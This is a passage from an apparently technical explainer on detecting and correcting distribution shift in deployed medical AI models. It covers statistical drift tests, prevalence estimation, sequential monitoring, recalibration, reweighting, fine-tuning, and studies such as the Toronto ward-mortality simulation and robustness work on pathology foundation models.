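Suppose 80% of patients used to score 20 or less, 70% do now, and the gap is no wider at any other score. Then $D$ is 0.10. With 500 patients in each window, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.086 only 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.10 would raise an alarm at the usual 5% level. With 4,000 patients in each window, a gap of about 0.03 would raise an alarm.

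Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many numbers at once. It needs a similarity function $\kappa$, which equals 1 for two identical images and approaches 0 as their compressed versions get farther apart. For $m$ reference images $z_i$ and $n$ new images $z'_j$, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, give the estimate

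$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(z_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(z'_i,z'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\kappa(z_i,z'_j).$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each window, and the last is twice the average similarity between windows. If both windows come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is unusually large, researchers pool the images and repeatedly split them at random into two new groups. The p-value is the share of these splits in which the groups differ at least as much as the real windows, and the detector raises an alarm when it falls below a chosen level.

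These tests are less likely to detect a shift when the windows contain few images. Kore and colleagues replaced a growing share of the images in the new window with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images per window, the p-value fell below 5% once they had replaced 40% of the images, but with 500 images per window it never fell below 10%. A small radiology department might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

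### Estimating how common a disease has become

If only prevalence has changed, a hospital can estimate the new prevalence without any new diagnoses, using the model's outputs on new patients and its error rates on old ones. This method, black-box shift estimation, comes from a 2018 paper by Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola.

Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of reference patients for whom the model predicts class $i$ and the true class is $j$. These shares form the confusion matrix $C$. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of new patients for whom the model predicts class $i$, and $w_j$ the factor by which class $j$ has become more common. Under prevalence shift, patients with a given condition look the same as before, so the model misclassifies them at the same rates. Therefore

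$$\mu_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w=C^{-1}\mu.$$

For a model that either alerts or stays silent, with an alert rate of $a$ among new patients, this becomes

$$\pi_Q=\frac{a-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

If a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 15% of new patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.15 − 0.10)/0.50, or 10%. In a sample of 500 patients, the alert rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which dividing by 0.50 doubles to about 3.2 points for the prevalence estimate. A weaker model has a smaller denominator and therefore a larger error, which is why *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) recommends such estimates mainly for "well-conditioned" models, those for which small errors in $\mu$ do not become large errors in $w$.

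The formula's prevalence estimate can be badly wrong if something other than prevalence has changed. Suppose a new scanner lowers the model's specificity to 0.85 while the prevalence stays at 7.1%. The model now flags about 18% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 16%. A hospital that corrected its predictions using this estimate would multiply every patient's odds of disease by about 2.6, so a predicted risk of 20% would become 39%. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a misplaced prevalence correction can drastically worsen calibration, although they did not test this. Conversely, adjusting images to cancel out the effect of a scanner does not correct probabilities that are wrong because the disease has become more common.

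### Telling prevalence shift from covariate shift

Roschewitz and colleagues developed a way to tell these cases apart without new diagnoses. They run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's predicted probability for each class and an MMD test on features from a separate neural network. That network was trained on images without diagnostic labels, so its features include details that a diagnostic model may discard, such as the look of images from a particular scanner.

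If the tests detect a shift, the researchers estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resample the reference images to match it. Then they compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If it remains, there is a covariate shift, and prevalence has changed as well if the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do.

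They tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, creating shifts by choosing which images to include. The output tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among the chest X-rays. With 250 mammography exams, they detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%. The feature tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts. The combined method identified prevalence shifts correctly 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% of the time with 1,000. When prevalence and image characteristics changed together, it was correct in 85% of cases with 1,000 images. It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, so a hospital would still need its equipment and admission records to find the cause.

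Kore and colleagues, by contrast, found that monitoring the model's outputs alone was nearly as sensitive to shift as monitoring the outputs and images together. A plausible reason is that their model produced probabilities for 14 findings, which carry more information about a patient than a single probability of pneumonia.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A hospital that runs one every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and if the daily results are independent, it has more than a 50% chance of at least one in the first two weeks. Running separate tests on 14 independent findings would give it the same chance of a false alarm in a single day.

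The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Roschewitz and colleagues apply it to their output and feature tests. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes the tests less sensitive. Over a year of daily tests, each test would need a significance level of about 0.00014. With 500 patients per window, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap needed for an alarm would rise from 0.086 to 0.14. An MMD test with 999 reshuffles could never raise an alarm, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.001. A hospital with many monitors could instead limit the share of its alarms that are false, and Dolin and colleagues point to versions of this approach for continuous use.

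Bonferroni also requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but a hospital may use a model for years. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence from one patient to the next, and many work like a series of bets.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, before each new patient, that the patient's score will be above the old median. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. While nothing has changed, wins and losses are equally likely and the bets are fair. A result called Ville's inequality says that when all bets are fair, the gambler's money $W_t$ is unlikely ever to become large:

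$$P\big(W_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t\big)\le\alpha.$$

If staff raise an alarm when the money reaches 20 dollars, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often they check and however long they continue. If a shift puts 65% of patients above the old median, the money typically reaches 20 dollars after about 75 patients. If only 55% are above it, the money typically doesn't grow with these stakes, but smaller stakes, with multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9, would reach 20 dollars after about 600 patients. The choice of bet affects how quickly the test finds a shift but not the 5% limit on false alarms.

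In practice, nobody knows the old median exactly. Some tests deal with this by adding each new patient to the comparison group, but after a shift the new patients build up in that group, so later ones stop looking unusual. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) keeps the reference group fixed and calculates fair odds from how earlier patients ranked against it.

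Many of these guarantees assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that until a shift occurs, their order carries no information. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that the scores in a monitored stream can depend on one another, which breaks this assumption. Hospital data often have this problem. CHARTwatch, the Toronto warning system, scored each patient every hour, so one very sick patient with a long stay could supply dozens of similar high scores. Using one score per patient would help, but outbreaks and seasons would still make patients admitted around the same time similar.

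Control charts, long used in factories, are simpler. They plot a measurement over time with limits for its normal range. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes their use at a Dutch hospital to monitor models that outline organs and treatment targets on radiotherapy scans. Clinicians there correct each outline before treatment, so the size of the correction gives a quick measure of the model's error.

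In six months and 3,093 outlines, the charts flagged 93 outliers, of which 12 were human errors. They also flagged 16 shifts in trend, defined as nine results in a row on one side of the usual value. Four of these shifts were for the humerus, the upper-arm bone, and came after a software upgrade; staff had noticed the same decline. The other 12 were temporary and stayed within the control limits. Some may have been chance, since a fair coin produces a new run of nine or more identical results about once in 500 tosses. The researchers did not measure how many real problems the charts missed.

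### Harmless alarms and invisible harm

Even a correct alarm may not mean that predictions have become worse. Kore and colleagues' combined detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay, while the model's AUROC, averaged over 14 general findings, barely changed. That average is limited evidence of safety because it does not measure how well the model performed on patients with the new disease. Software also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues note that such labels can become less accurate after a shift.

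*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector can raise an alarm over a harmless change in a model's internal numbers. The researchers used chest X-ray models whose last layer calculates the outputs from 1,024 internal numbers, $h$, as $Wh+b$. Adding a change $\delta$ to $h$ leaves every output the same if $W\delta=0$. The researchers made six such changes. A detector that used a compressed version of the internal numbers raised an alarm every time, and one that used the outputs never did.

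They also altered the images in 30 ways, for instance by blurring them or reducing the contrast. The internal detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. When the researchers measured damage by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, the average change in the predicted probabilities best predicted it. When they measured damage by the loss of AUROC, an internal signal was the best predictor, and the average change in the predicted probabilities did worse than guessing the average loss. A hospital therefore needs to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses what to monitor. The alterations were artificial, and both models had AUROCs below the researchers' own minimum of 0.75. But two further models above that minimum gave the same result for the harmless changes.

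A harmful shift that raises no alarm is the more serious problem. A pure concept shift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, and therefore that of the model's outputs too, so a detector that uses only inputs and outputs cannot detect it. Kore and colleagues suggest waiting for an input alarm before paying for new labels. This saves money, but a pure concept shift would never trigger the alarm, so a hospital also needs to compare predictions with outcomes routinely. That comparison should include calibration. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking of patients stayed stable while the predicted probabilities became less accurate.

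There is some evidence that changes in the data coincide with changes in model performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied MIMIC-IV, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019. They trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital from demographics and diagnosis and procedure codes, then tested every model on every year. Separately, they grouped the years by how similar their input data were.

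Both analyses split the years into two groups, before and after about 2014. The likely cause is the move from ICD-9, a disease classification with about 13,000 codes, to ICD-10, which has about 68,000. The models generally did best on years from the same group as their training data, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters common to both systems. The death rate was stable, so prevalence shift does not explain the result.

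The match between the two groupings was statistically significant for nearly every performance measure. This is limited evidence because there were only 12 years, and any two timelines that each split near the middle will largely agree. The database also disguises dates, so a year could be off by one, which may have made the break look sharper. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups, their main conclusions held. A hospital would in any case know about a change of coding system in advance and could test its models before the switch.

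### Estimating harm without waiting for outcomes

Some newer methods try to raise an alarm only when a model has become less accurate. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models for this purpose. Models that fit the same training data tend to agree on patients like those in the data, because the data tightly constrain their predictions, but they may disagree on unfamiliar patients.

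Their method, D3M, trains a network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one. The researchers take a batch of familiar patients, draw many sets of predictions from this range, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model. They repeat this for many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal. Once the model is in use, they do the same with a batch of new patients and raise an alarm if the highest disagreement rate exceeds, for example, 90% of the normal values.

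Given 50 cases, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts in a set of lymph-node slides from several hospitals. On a small heart-disease dataset it detected 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points across runs. The researchers also used a large set of hospital records to train models to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 stayed accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older ones, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change, but so did every method they compared it with. D3M cannot detect a pure concept shift, and it would probably miss a failure in which all the plausible models rely on the same shortcut.

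*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses an ambiguity familiar in hospitals. If recorded lactate levels fall, the patients may be healthier, or the system may be filling gaps left by a broken laboratory link with normal values. The true data $X$ have changed in the first case, but only the recorded data $X^*$ have changed in the second.

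Choosing the wrong explanation for a shift leads to bad estimates of performance. In one example, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, to measure a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. A method that assumes the customers have changed gave an F1 estimate that was off by 0.01 when that was true and by 0.16 when the real cause was a failed link between data tables. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 when there was such a fault and by 0.41 when the customers had changed.

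The researchers reproduce both the data fault and the change in population in older data with known outcomes. They read the type and rate of the fault from the data pipeline's logs and introduce it into the old records. They then give more weight to the kinds of people who have become more common, using only variables that the fault did not affect, and measure the model's performance. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much fixing it would improve performance. On a benchmark of 12 datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 4.8 points when they assumed no change, 4.0 with reweighting alone, and 2.6 with the full method.

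In a 12-week simulation with the music service, one fault affected a large share of the records but was hardly worth repairing. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Like other forms of reweighting, the method assumes that people with the same data still have the same risk. The main experiments assumed that engineers had identified every fault, and nobody has yet reported using the method in a hospital.

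A few true outcomes can replace some of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that methods without any labels can guarantee a false-alarm rate only by assuming something about the model's calibration, which may be exactly what is in doubt. It combines guessed labels for many patients with true labels for a few. Write $\tilde\ell$ for the loss calculated from a guessed label and $\ell$ for the true loss. With $N$ unlabeled patients and $n$ labeled ones, the basic estimate is

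$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\ell_j-\tilde\ell_j\big).$$

If the guesses imply an error rate of 8% among 5,000 patients, but radiologists check 100 of these patients and find 11 errors where the guesses implied 8, the estimate rises to 11%. The correction works under any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the checked patients are a random sample of current patients.

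### When alerts change the outcomes

Once staff act on a model's alerts, patient outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the alerts. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating without intervention, and staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of the cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If engineers then halve its predictions, similar patients may fall below the alert threshold and lose the care that was protecting them.

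Conversely, a model can look accurate because its predictions lead to harm, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients will die, and the predictions will appear correct.

Clinicians' corrections can also reflect factors other than the model's accuracy. Van Acht and colleagues found that staff tended to change the software's outlines less in routine use than during the initial tests, though not to a statistically significant degree. Staff may have come to trust the software too much, but they had also been told not to spend long on errors that do not affect treatment. Alerts can change a model's inputs too. When a CHARTwatch alert leads nurses to check vital signs every four hours, the model receives more measurements for that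 patient.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses 30-day readmission as its example and argues that a monitoring team has to define what it measures in causal terms, such as how well the model predicts what would happen without the model's influence. Estimating this from ordinary records requires assumptions about why some patients received extra care and others did not.

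A hospital could avoid many of those assumptions by withholding the scores for a randomly chosen group of patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires current data on patients treated without it. Patients in that group would lose any benefit the scores provide, so the hospital has reason to keep the group small and to check that it is needed. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes using a limited number of cases to test whether predictions are affecting outcomes at all. A hospital could repeat this test at intervals because the effect may change over time.

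## Recalibrating, updating and retraining models after a shift

When a model becomes less accurate, a hospital can change anything from the alert threshold to the whole model. *Learning from drops*, a review of models for liquid biopsies (cancer tests on blood and other body fluids), recommends matching the size of the update to the kind of failure and the amount of new data. Larger updates involve estimating more parameters, so they require data from more patients.

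| Remedy | What it changes | What it can repair | New data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The score that sets off an alert | Too many or too few alerts from a model that still ranks patients well | Recent scores and some outcomes |
| Recalibration | Every probability, by one formula | Prevalence shift, or a treatment that changes everyone's odds alike | The new prevalence, or a modest number of outcomes |
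| Importance weighting | How much each old patient counts in training | Covariate shift between groups that overlap | Inputs without outcomes |
| Local fine-tuning | Some or all parameters, starting from the old model | A new scanner, or a moderate concept shift | Local patients with outcomes |
| Full retraining | Everything | A large concept shift, or new kinds of input | Many recent patients with outcomes |

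### New thresholds and recalibration

After a pure prevalence shift, the ranking of patients is still sound, so a hospital can restore a workable number of alerts by moving the threshold. But the displayed probabilities stay wrong, and doctors may rely on them. Recalibration corrects these probabilities. For a prevalence shift, it multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the factor given earlier, the odds of disease in the new population divided by the odds in the old one.

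Kawasaki disease is a childhood illness that inflames the blood vessels and can cause aneurysms in the arteries of the heart. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports that medium to giant aneurysms developed in 2.4% of patients from Suzhou and 9.7% of those from Fuzhou. If a model calibrated for Suzhou gives a child in Fuzhou a 10% risk, the child's predicted odds are 0.111. The odds of these aneurysms are 0.0246 in Suzhou and 0.107 in Fuzhou, so the correction factor is their ratio, 4.37. Multiplying the child's odds by this factor gives 0.485, a risk of 33%. A Fuzhou doctor who wants to act at a true risk of 10% could get the same alerts by using the uncorrected probabilities and lowering the threshold to 2.5%.

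In logarithms, the correction adds the same number to every patient's log-odds. If $p$ is the model's probability and $p'$ the corrected one, the general form is

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

with $b=1$ and, in this example, $a=1.47$. The Kawasaki researchers used intercept-only recalibration, which estimates $a$ from the outcomes of new patients. That also covers a new treatment that lowers everyone's odds by the same factor. Estimating the slope $b$ as well corrects predictions that are too extreme ($b$ below 1) or too cautious ($b$ above 1). As long as $b$ is positive, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

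*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* tested three ways of updating a model of complications after lung surgery for Chinese patients. The first changed only the intercept, from −2.465 to −3.119, which nearly halved every patient's predicted odds of complications. The second also multiplied every coefficient by about 1.34. The third re-estimated all the coefficients. The coefficient for chronic kidney disease rose tenfold, and open-chest surgery went from raising the predicted risk to lowering it. All three versions were adequately calibrated, and the full refit raised the AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.703. Such a small gain is weak support for reversing the effect of open surgery. The reversal may reflect chance or how local surgeons chose patients for open surgery.

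Repeated updating seems to follow the same pattern. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every strategy did better than not updating the model, but neither refitting nor a statistical procedure for choosing the size of each update ever did better than recalibration, and refitting often needed much more data. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* also supports simple methods. Intercept recalibration was generally consistent across periods and regions, while a model fitted only to the target group varied more in some settings.

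A hospital without new outcomes can estimate prevalence from the model's outputs if nothing else has changed. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) tested this on 30 medical classification tasks. The researchers found that ignoring a prevalence shift could seriously damage calibration, threshold choice and performance estimates, and that prevalence estimated from the data was accurate enough to adjust a trained classifier.

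### Giving old patients new weights

Importance weighting addresses covariate shift. It trains the model again on the old patients but gives more weight to those who resemble the new ones. Each patient's weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

where the two terms are the densities of patients with data $x$ in the new and old populations. If the risk for a given $x$ has stayed the same, the weighted average loss over old patients equals the ordinary average loss over new ones:

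$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

The method fails when the groups barely overlap. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training patients are over 80, while half of the new hospital's patients are. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 25, and each of the other 980 a weight of 0.51. The 20 older patients supply half the total weight, so a few unusual cases among them could distort the model. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 78, so the 1,000 weighted patients carry about as much information as 78 unweighted ones. If the training data contain nobody over 80, calculating the weight requires division by zero, and reweighting can't replace the missing cases.

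Overlap gets worse as the number of variables grows. Developers often estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old patients from new ones. With images, the classifier may be right almost every time, as Zech and colleagues' network was when identifying hospitals. The estimated weights then become very large for a few images and close to zero for the rest.

*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes that when a model moves from one hospital to another, developers adapt it only for patient groups found at both and flag the other groups for more data or separate validation. It is not yet known how much the hospitals' patient groups must overlap for this to work better than training a new model from scratch.

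### Local fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on local patients, sometimes changing only its last layer. It can help a great deal when the original setting was very different from the local one. *CardioMeta* (2026) trained a model for diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease on a US population survey, then applied it to hospital records from Boston. AUROC and calibration became much worse. The hospital patients were sicker, and their diagnoses came from medical records instead of standardized survey measurements. Limited fine-tuning recovered part of the loss.

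Sometimes a model does worse at a new hospital for reasons that local training cannot fix. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) tested a model that detects self-harm from nurses' notes at two other hospitals. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.887 at the original hospital, 0.884 at the second and 0.816 at the third. Training the model's final stage on the third hospital's notes raised the AUPRC there only to 0.824. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the hospital's patients or notes. A lower rate of self-harm could also explain part of it, because AUPRC falls when prevalence falls.

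*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes two repairs to models that outline structures in eye scans. Developers had trained the first model on healthy eyes. In an eye with macular degeneration, it labelled a detached layer of the retina as the blood-rich layer behind it. Fine-tuning on newly annotated scans of diseased eyes largely corrected the error in the example shown.

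The second model failed on scans from an older device. The team used the original model to label those scans, then trained a "student" model on strongly altered versions of them with these labels. The alterations make the student less dependent on how one device's images look. This method avoids new annotation, but the student can learn the original model's mistakes. Ong and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how few new scans such repairs require.

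### From alarm to update in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used past records to simulate the whole process, from alarm to update, for one kind of model. The data covered 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, the model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. It used 91 variables from laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative records.

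To choose a detector, the researchers altered the data in known ways, by adding random noise or swapping variables. They then compared several ways of compressing the records and several statistical tests. The best combination applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs.

The detector found shifts when the researchers applied the model to patients under 65, and the shifts were larger for younger patients. It also detected shifts in patients from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals, and when one hospital changed how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) it ran. The paper dates the BNP change to 2015 and the D-dimer change to 2018 in one place, but reverses the dates in another.

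The detector found no significant shift between men and women, or after two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test in 2015. The detector used only the model's outputs, which the new test may have barely affected.

The researchers detected no shift when they compared all patients from the COVID-19 pandemic with earlier ones, but a rolling 14-day window showed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling the pandemic months probably obscured a few unusual weeks. The researchers chose 14 days partly because the average stay was just under two weeks.

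Models trained at the five academic hospitals transferred to the two community hospitals, but not the other way around. Moving a community model to the academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 while the AUPRC fell by 0.26. The researchers suggest that nursing-home admissions and differences between city and suburb may be involved. The pattern could also arise if the academic hospitals, which had more than twice as many encounters, treat most kinds of community patient along with other kinds, because their training data would then cover nearly all the kinds of patient seen at the community hospitals.

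Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training on community data alone raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but the results varied too much to distinguish the two gains. More data did not always help. Fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community data steadily worsened performance at academic hospitals, and the best model for one hospital was trained without data from another. Those two hospitals differed by 17 percentage points in the share of patients in a diagnostic category that consisted mainly of palliative care.

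The researchers then simulated updating from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best settings were an updating window of 120 days, a 60-day lookback to allow for late outcomes, 1,000 encounters per test and an alarm threshold of p = 0.01. Training for too long on the new data caused the model to overfit and lose patterns it had learned earlier. Updating on all recent patients worked better than updating only on those the model had predicted correctly or flagged as high-risk. The researchers appear to have tuned these settings on the same 18 months in which they measured the benefit, so a hospital would probably see a somewhat smaller benefit.

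They report that shift-triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic, with a standard deviation of 0.02. This is almost certainly an error. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the locked model would have scored 0.56 at most. If the updated model had reached 0.87, the highest figure in the paper's breakdown by diagnosis, the locked one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. The paper doesn't describe performance that poor, and the other gains it reports from retraining are 0.04 or 0.05. The gain from pooling data at academic hospitals is also given as 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so 0.44 may be a misprint of 0.04, but this is a guess. The reported p-value of 0.007 supports some improvement, but its size is unknown.

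### Training a model to resist shift

Developers can also try to prevent the damage from a shift by training on data from several hospitals from the start. Pooling works best when every hospital contributes patients with and without the disease. Otherwise, the model can use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, as the pneumonia models did. Domain generalization methods try to make a model work at hospitals it has never seen. One approach penalizes the model during training if the hospital can be predicted from its internal representation of an image.

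Subasri and colleagues cite early benchmarks, from 2020 and 2021, in which such methods did no better than ordinary training on pooled data and made little difference when applied to hospital records.

A pathology foundation model learns general features from huge numbers of unlabeled tissue images, and developers then train a small classifier on top of it for each diagnosis. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that the features of ten public models revealed the medical center more accurately than the type of cancer, so the variety in their training images had not made differences in staining and scanning irrelevant. When classifiers built on these features made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with others from the same center.

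The paper introduced a robustness index based on each image's nearest neighbors in the model's internal space. In its later form, the index is

$$\text{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS},$$

where $SO$ counts neighbors with the same tissue class from other centers, and $OS$ counts neighbors with another class from the same center. An index of 1 means that none of the neighbors counted is there because of the center. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later comparison of 20 models found scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Even standardizing the stain colors and statistically adjusting the features for each center did not eliminate the loss of performance between centers.

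An average can hide the worst cases, and the index also leaves out any image with no relevant neighbors nearby. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that it used only 10% to 46% of the images in Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides. They instead scored every image by comparing its average distance to the five nearest images of each kind:

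$$\text{margin}=\frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}.$$

An image has a negative margin when it is closer to images from the same center with a different diagnosis than to images from other centers with the same diagnosis. Among 20 pathology models, the share of Camelyon images with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9.2% to 99.3%. Every model had a negative average margin for its worst tenth of images.

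The researchers also trained classifiers on data in which center and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, and models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 at centers in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. The method requires a center label for each image, so it cannot detect shortcuts that nobody has labeled.

Fine-tuning can make these models much less sensitive to the center. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, added a penalty for scanner differences while training a model for a specific task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead adapts the foundation model itself, for use in any task. The researchers used tissue samples stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. They trained each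 model to give similar features to the same spot of tissue across stains and scanners, and different features to different spots.

The robustness index rose for all seven models, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The researchers had used this index to decide when to stop training, so it favors the method. Average classification accuracy on the same benchmark hardly changed. On a separate set of 38 classification tasks, the average AUROC improved for every model. Several models became less well calibrated in another set of tests, so a hospital that adopts such a model may still need to recalibrate it.

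Foundation models for health records also routinely lose substantial performance when they move between institutions, according to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*. Larger models can be more accurate within a population. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), the AUROC for colorectal cancer in US patients rose from 0.83 to 0.87 as the model grew from 160 million to 2.4 billion parameters. That comparison concerns model size, so a hospital elsewhere would still need to test the model on its own patients.

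### What updating can damage

A model that learns from new patients can lose what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues warn that models are especially likely to forget rare conditions and small groups of patients, because the latest data may contain few of them. To limit forgetting, developers can mix old cases into the new training data, penalize large changes to the parameters, or freeze part of the model. Mixing in old cases works poorly after a concept shift, since their outcomes reflect the old relation between inputs and risk.

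The new data may also come from patients whose care the model has already improved. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* describes this problem for T-MACS, a model used in emergency departments. If doctors successfully treat patients with a certain warning sign because the model flags it, a retrained model may learn that the sign is harmless.

An update can raise average accuracy while harming a small group. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 9% for 95% of patients but doubles to 20% for the other 5%. The overall rate still falls to 9.55%, so the update would pass a check of the average. Shifts can also affect groups unevenly. In the Toronto study, after the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. To check each group, a hospital needs enough outcomes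 in each, and these may take years to collect for rare diseases.

### When to leave a model locked

A locked model avoids these risks, and if little has changed, an update may only add noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated this case with a constant event rate. The updated models ranked patients about as well as the locked one but were less well calibrated. When the event rate rose or fell steadily, the locked model's overall predictions drifted further from the true rate, though it still ranked patients just as well.

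The amount of new data is a rough guide to whether recalibrating will help. With 100 deaths among the new patients, the correction to every patient's odds of death has a margin of error of about ±20%. If the true drift is only 5%, recalibrating on those patients is more likely to make the predictions worse than better.

Some models also remain effective without updates. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models predicting death in hospital remained effective for more than a year after training, then gradually declined. A locked model is also easier to evaluate, because a trial or external validation tests one fixed version. With each update, that evidence applies less directly to the model in use, and regulators may want to review the change.

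Locking a model is a poor choice when care is changing quickly. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, soon became outdated because patient outcomes were improving so fast. The paper also notes that QRISK, a cardiovascular risk model, is now updated every year. Between updates it is in effect locked, so researchers can test each version before the next one replaces it.

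## How noise in wearable and clinical sensors changes predictions

Updating a model only makes sense if the new data describe the patients correctly, and sensors sometimes record inaccurately. How much a bad recording changes a prediction depends on how the sensor works and whether the fault looks like a sign of disease.

### How pulse and heart signals go wrong

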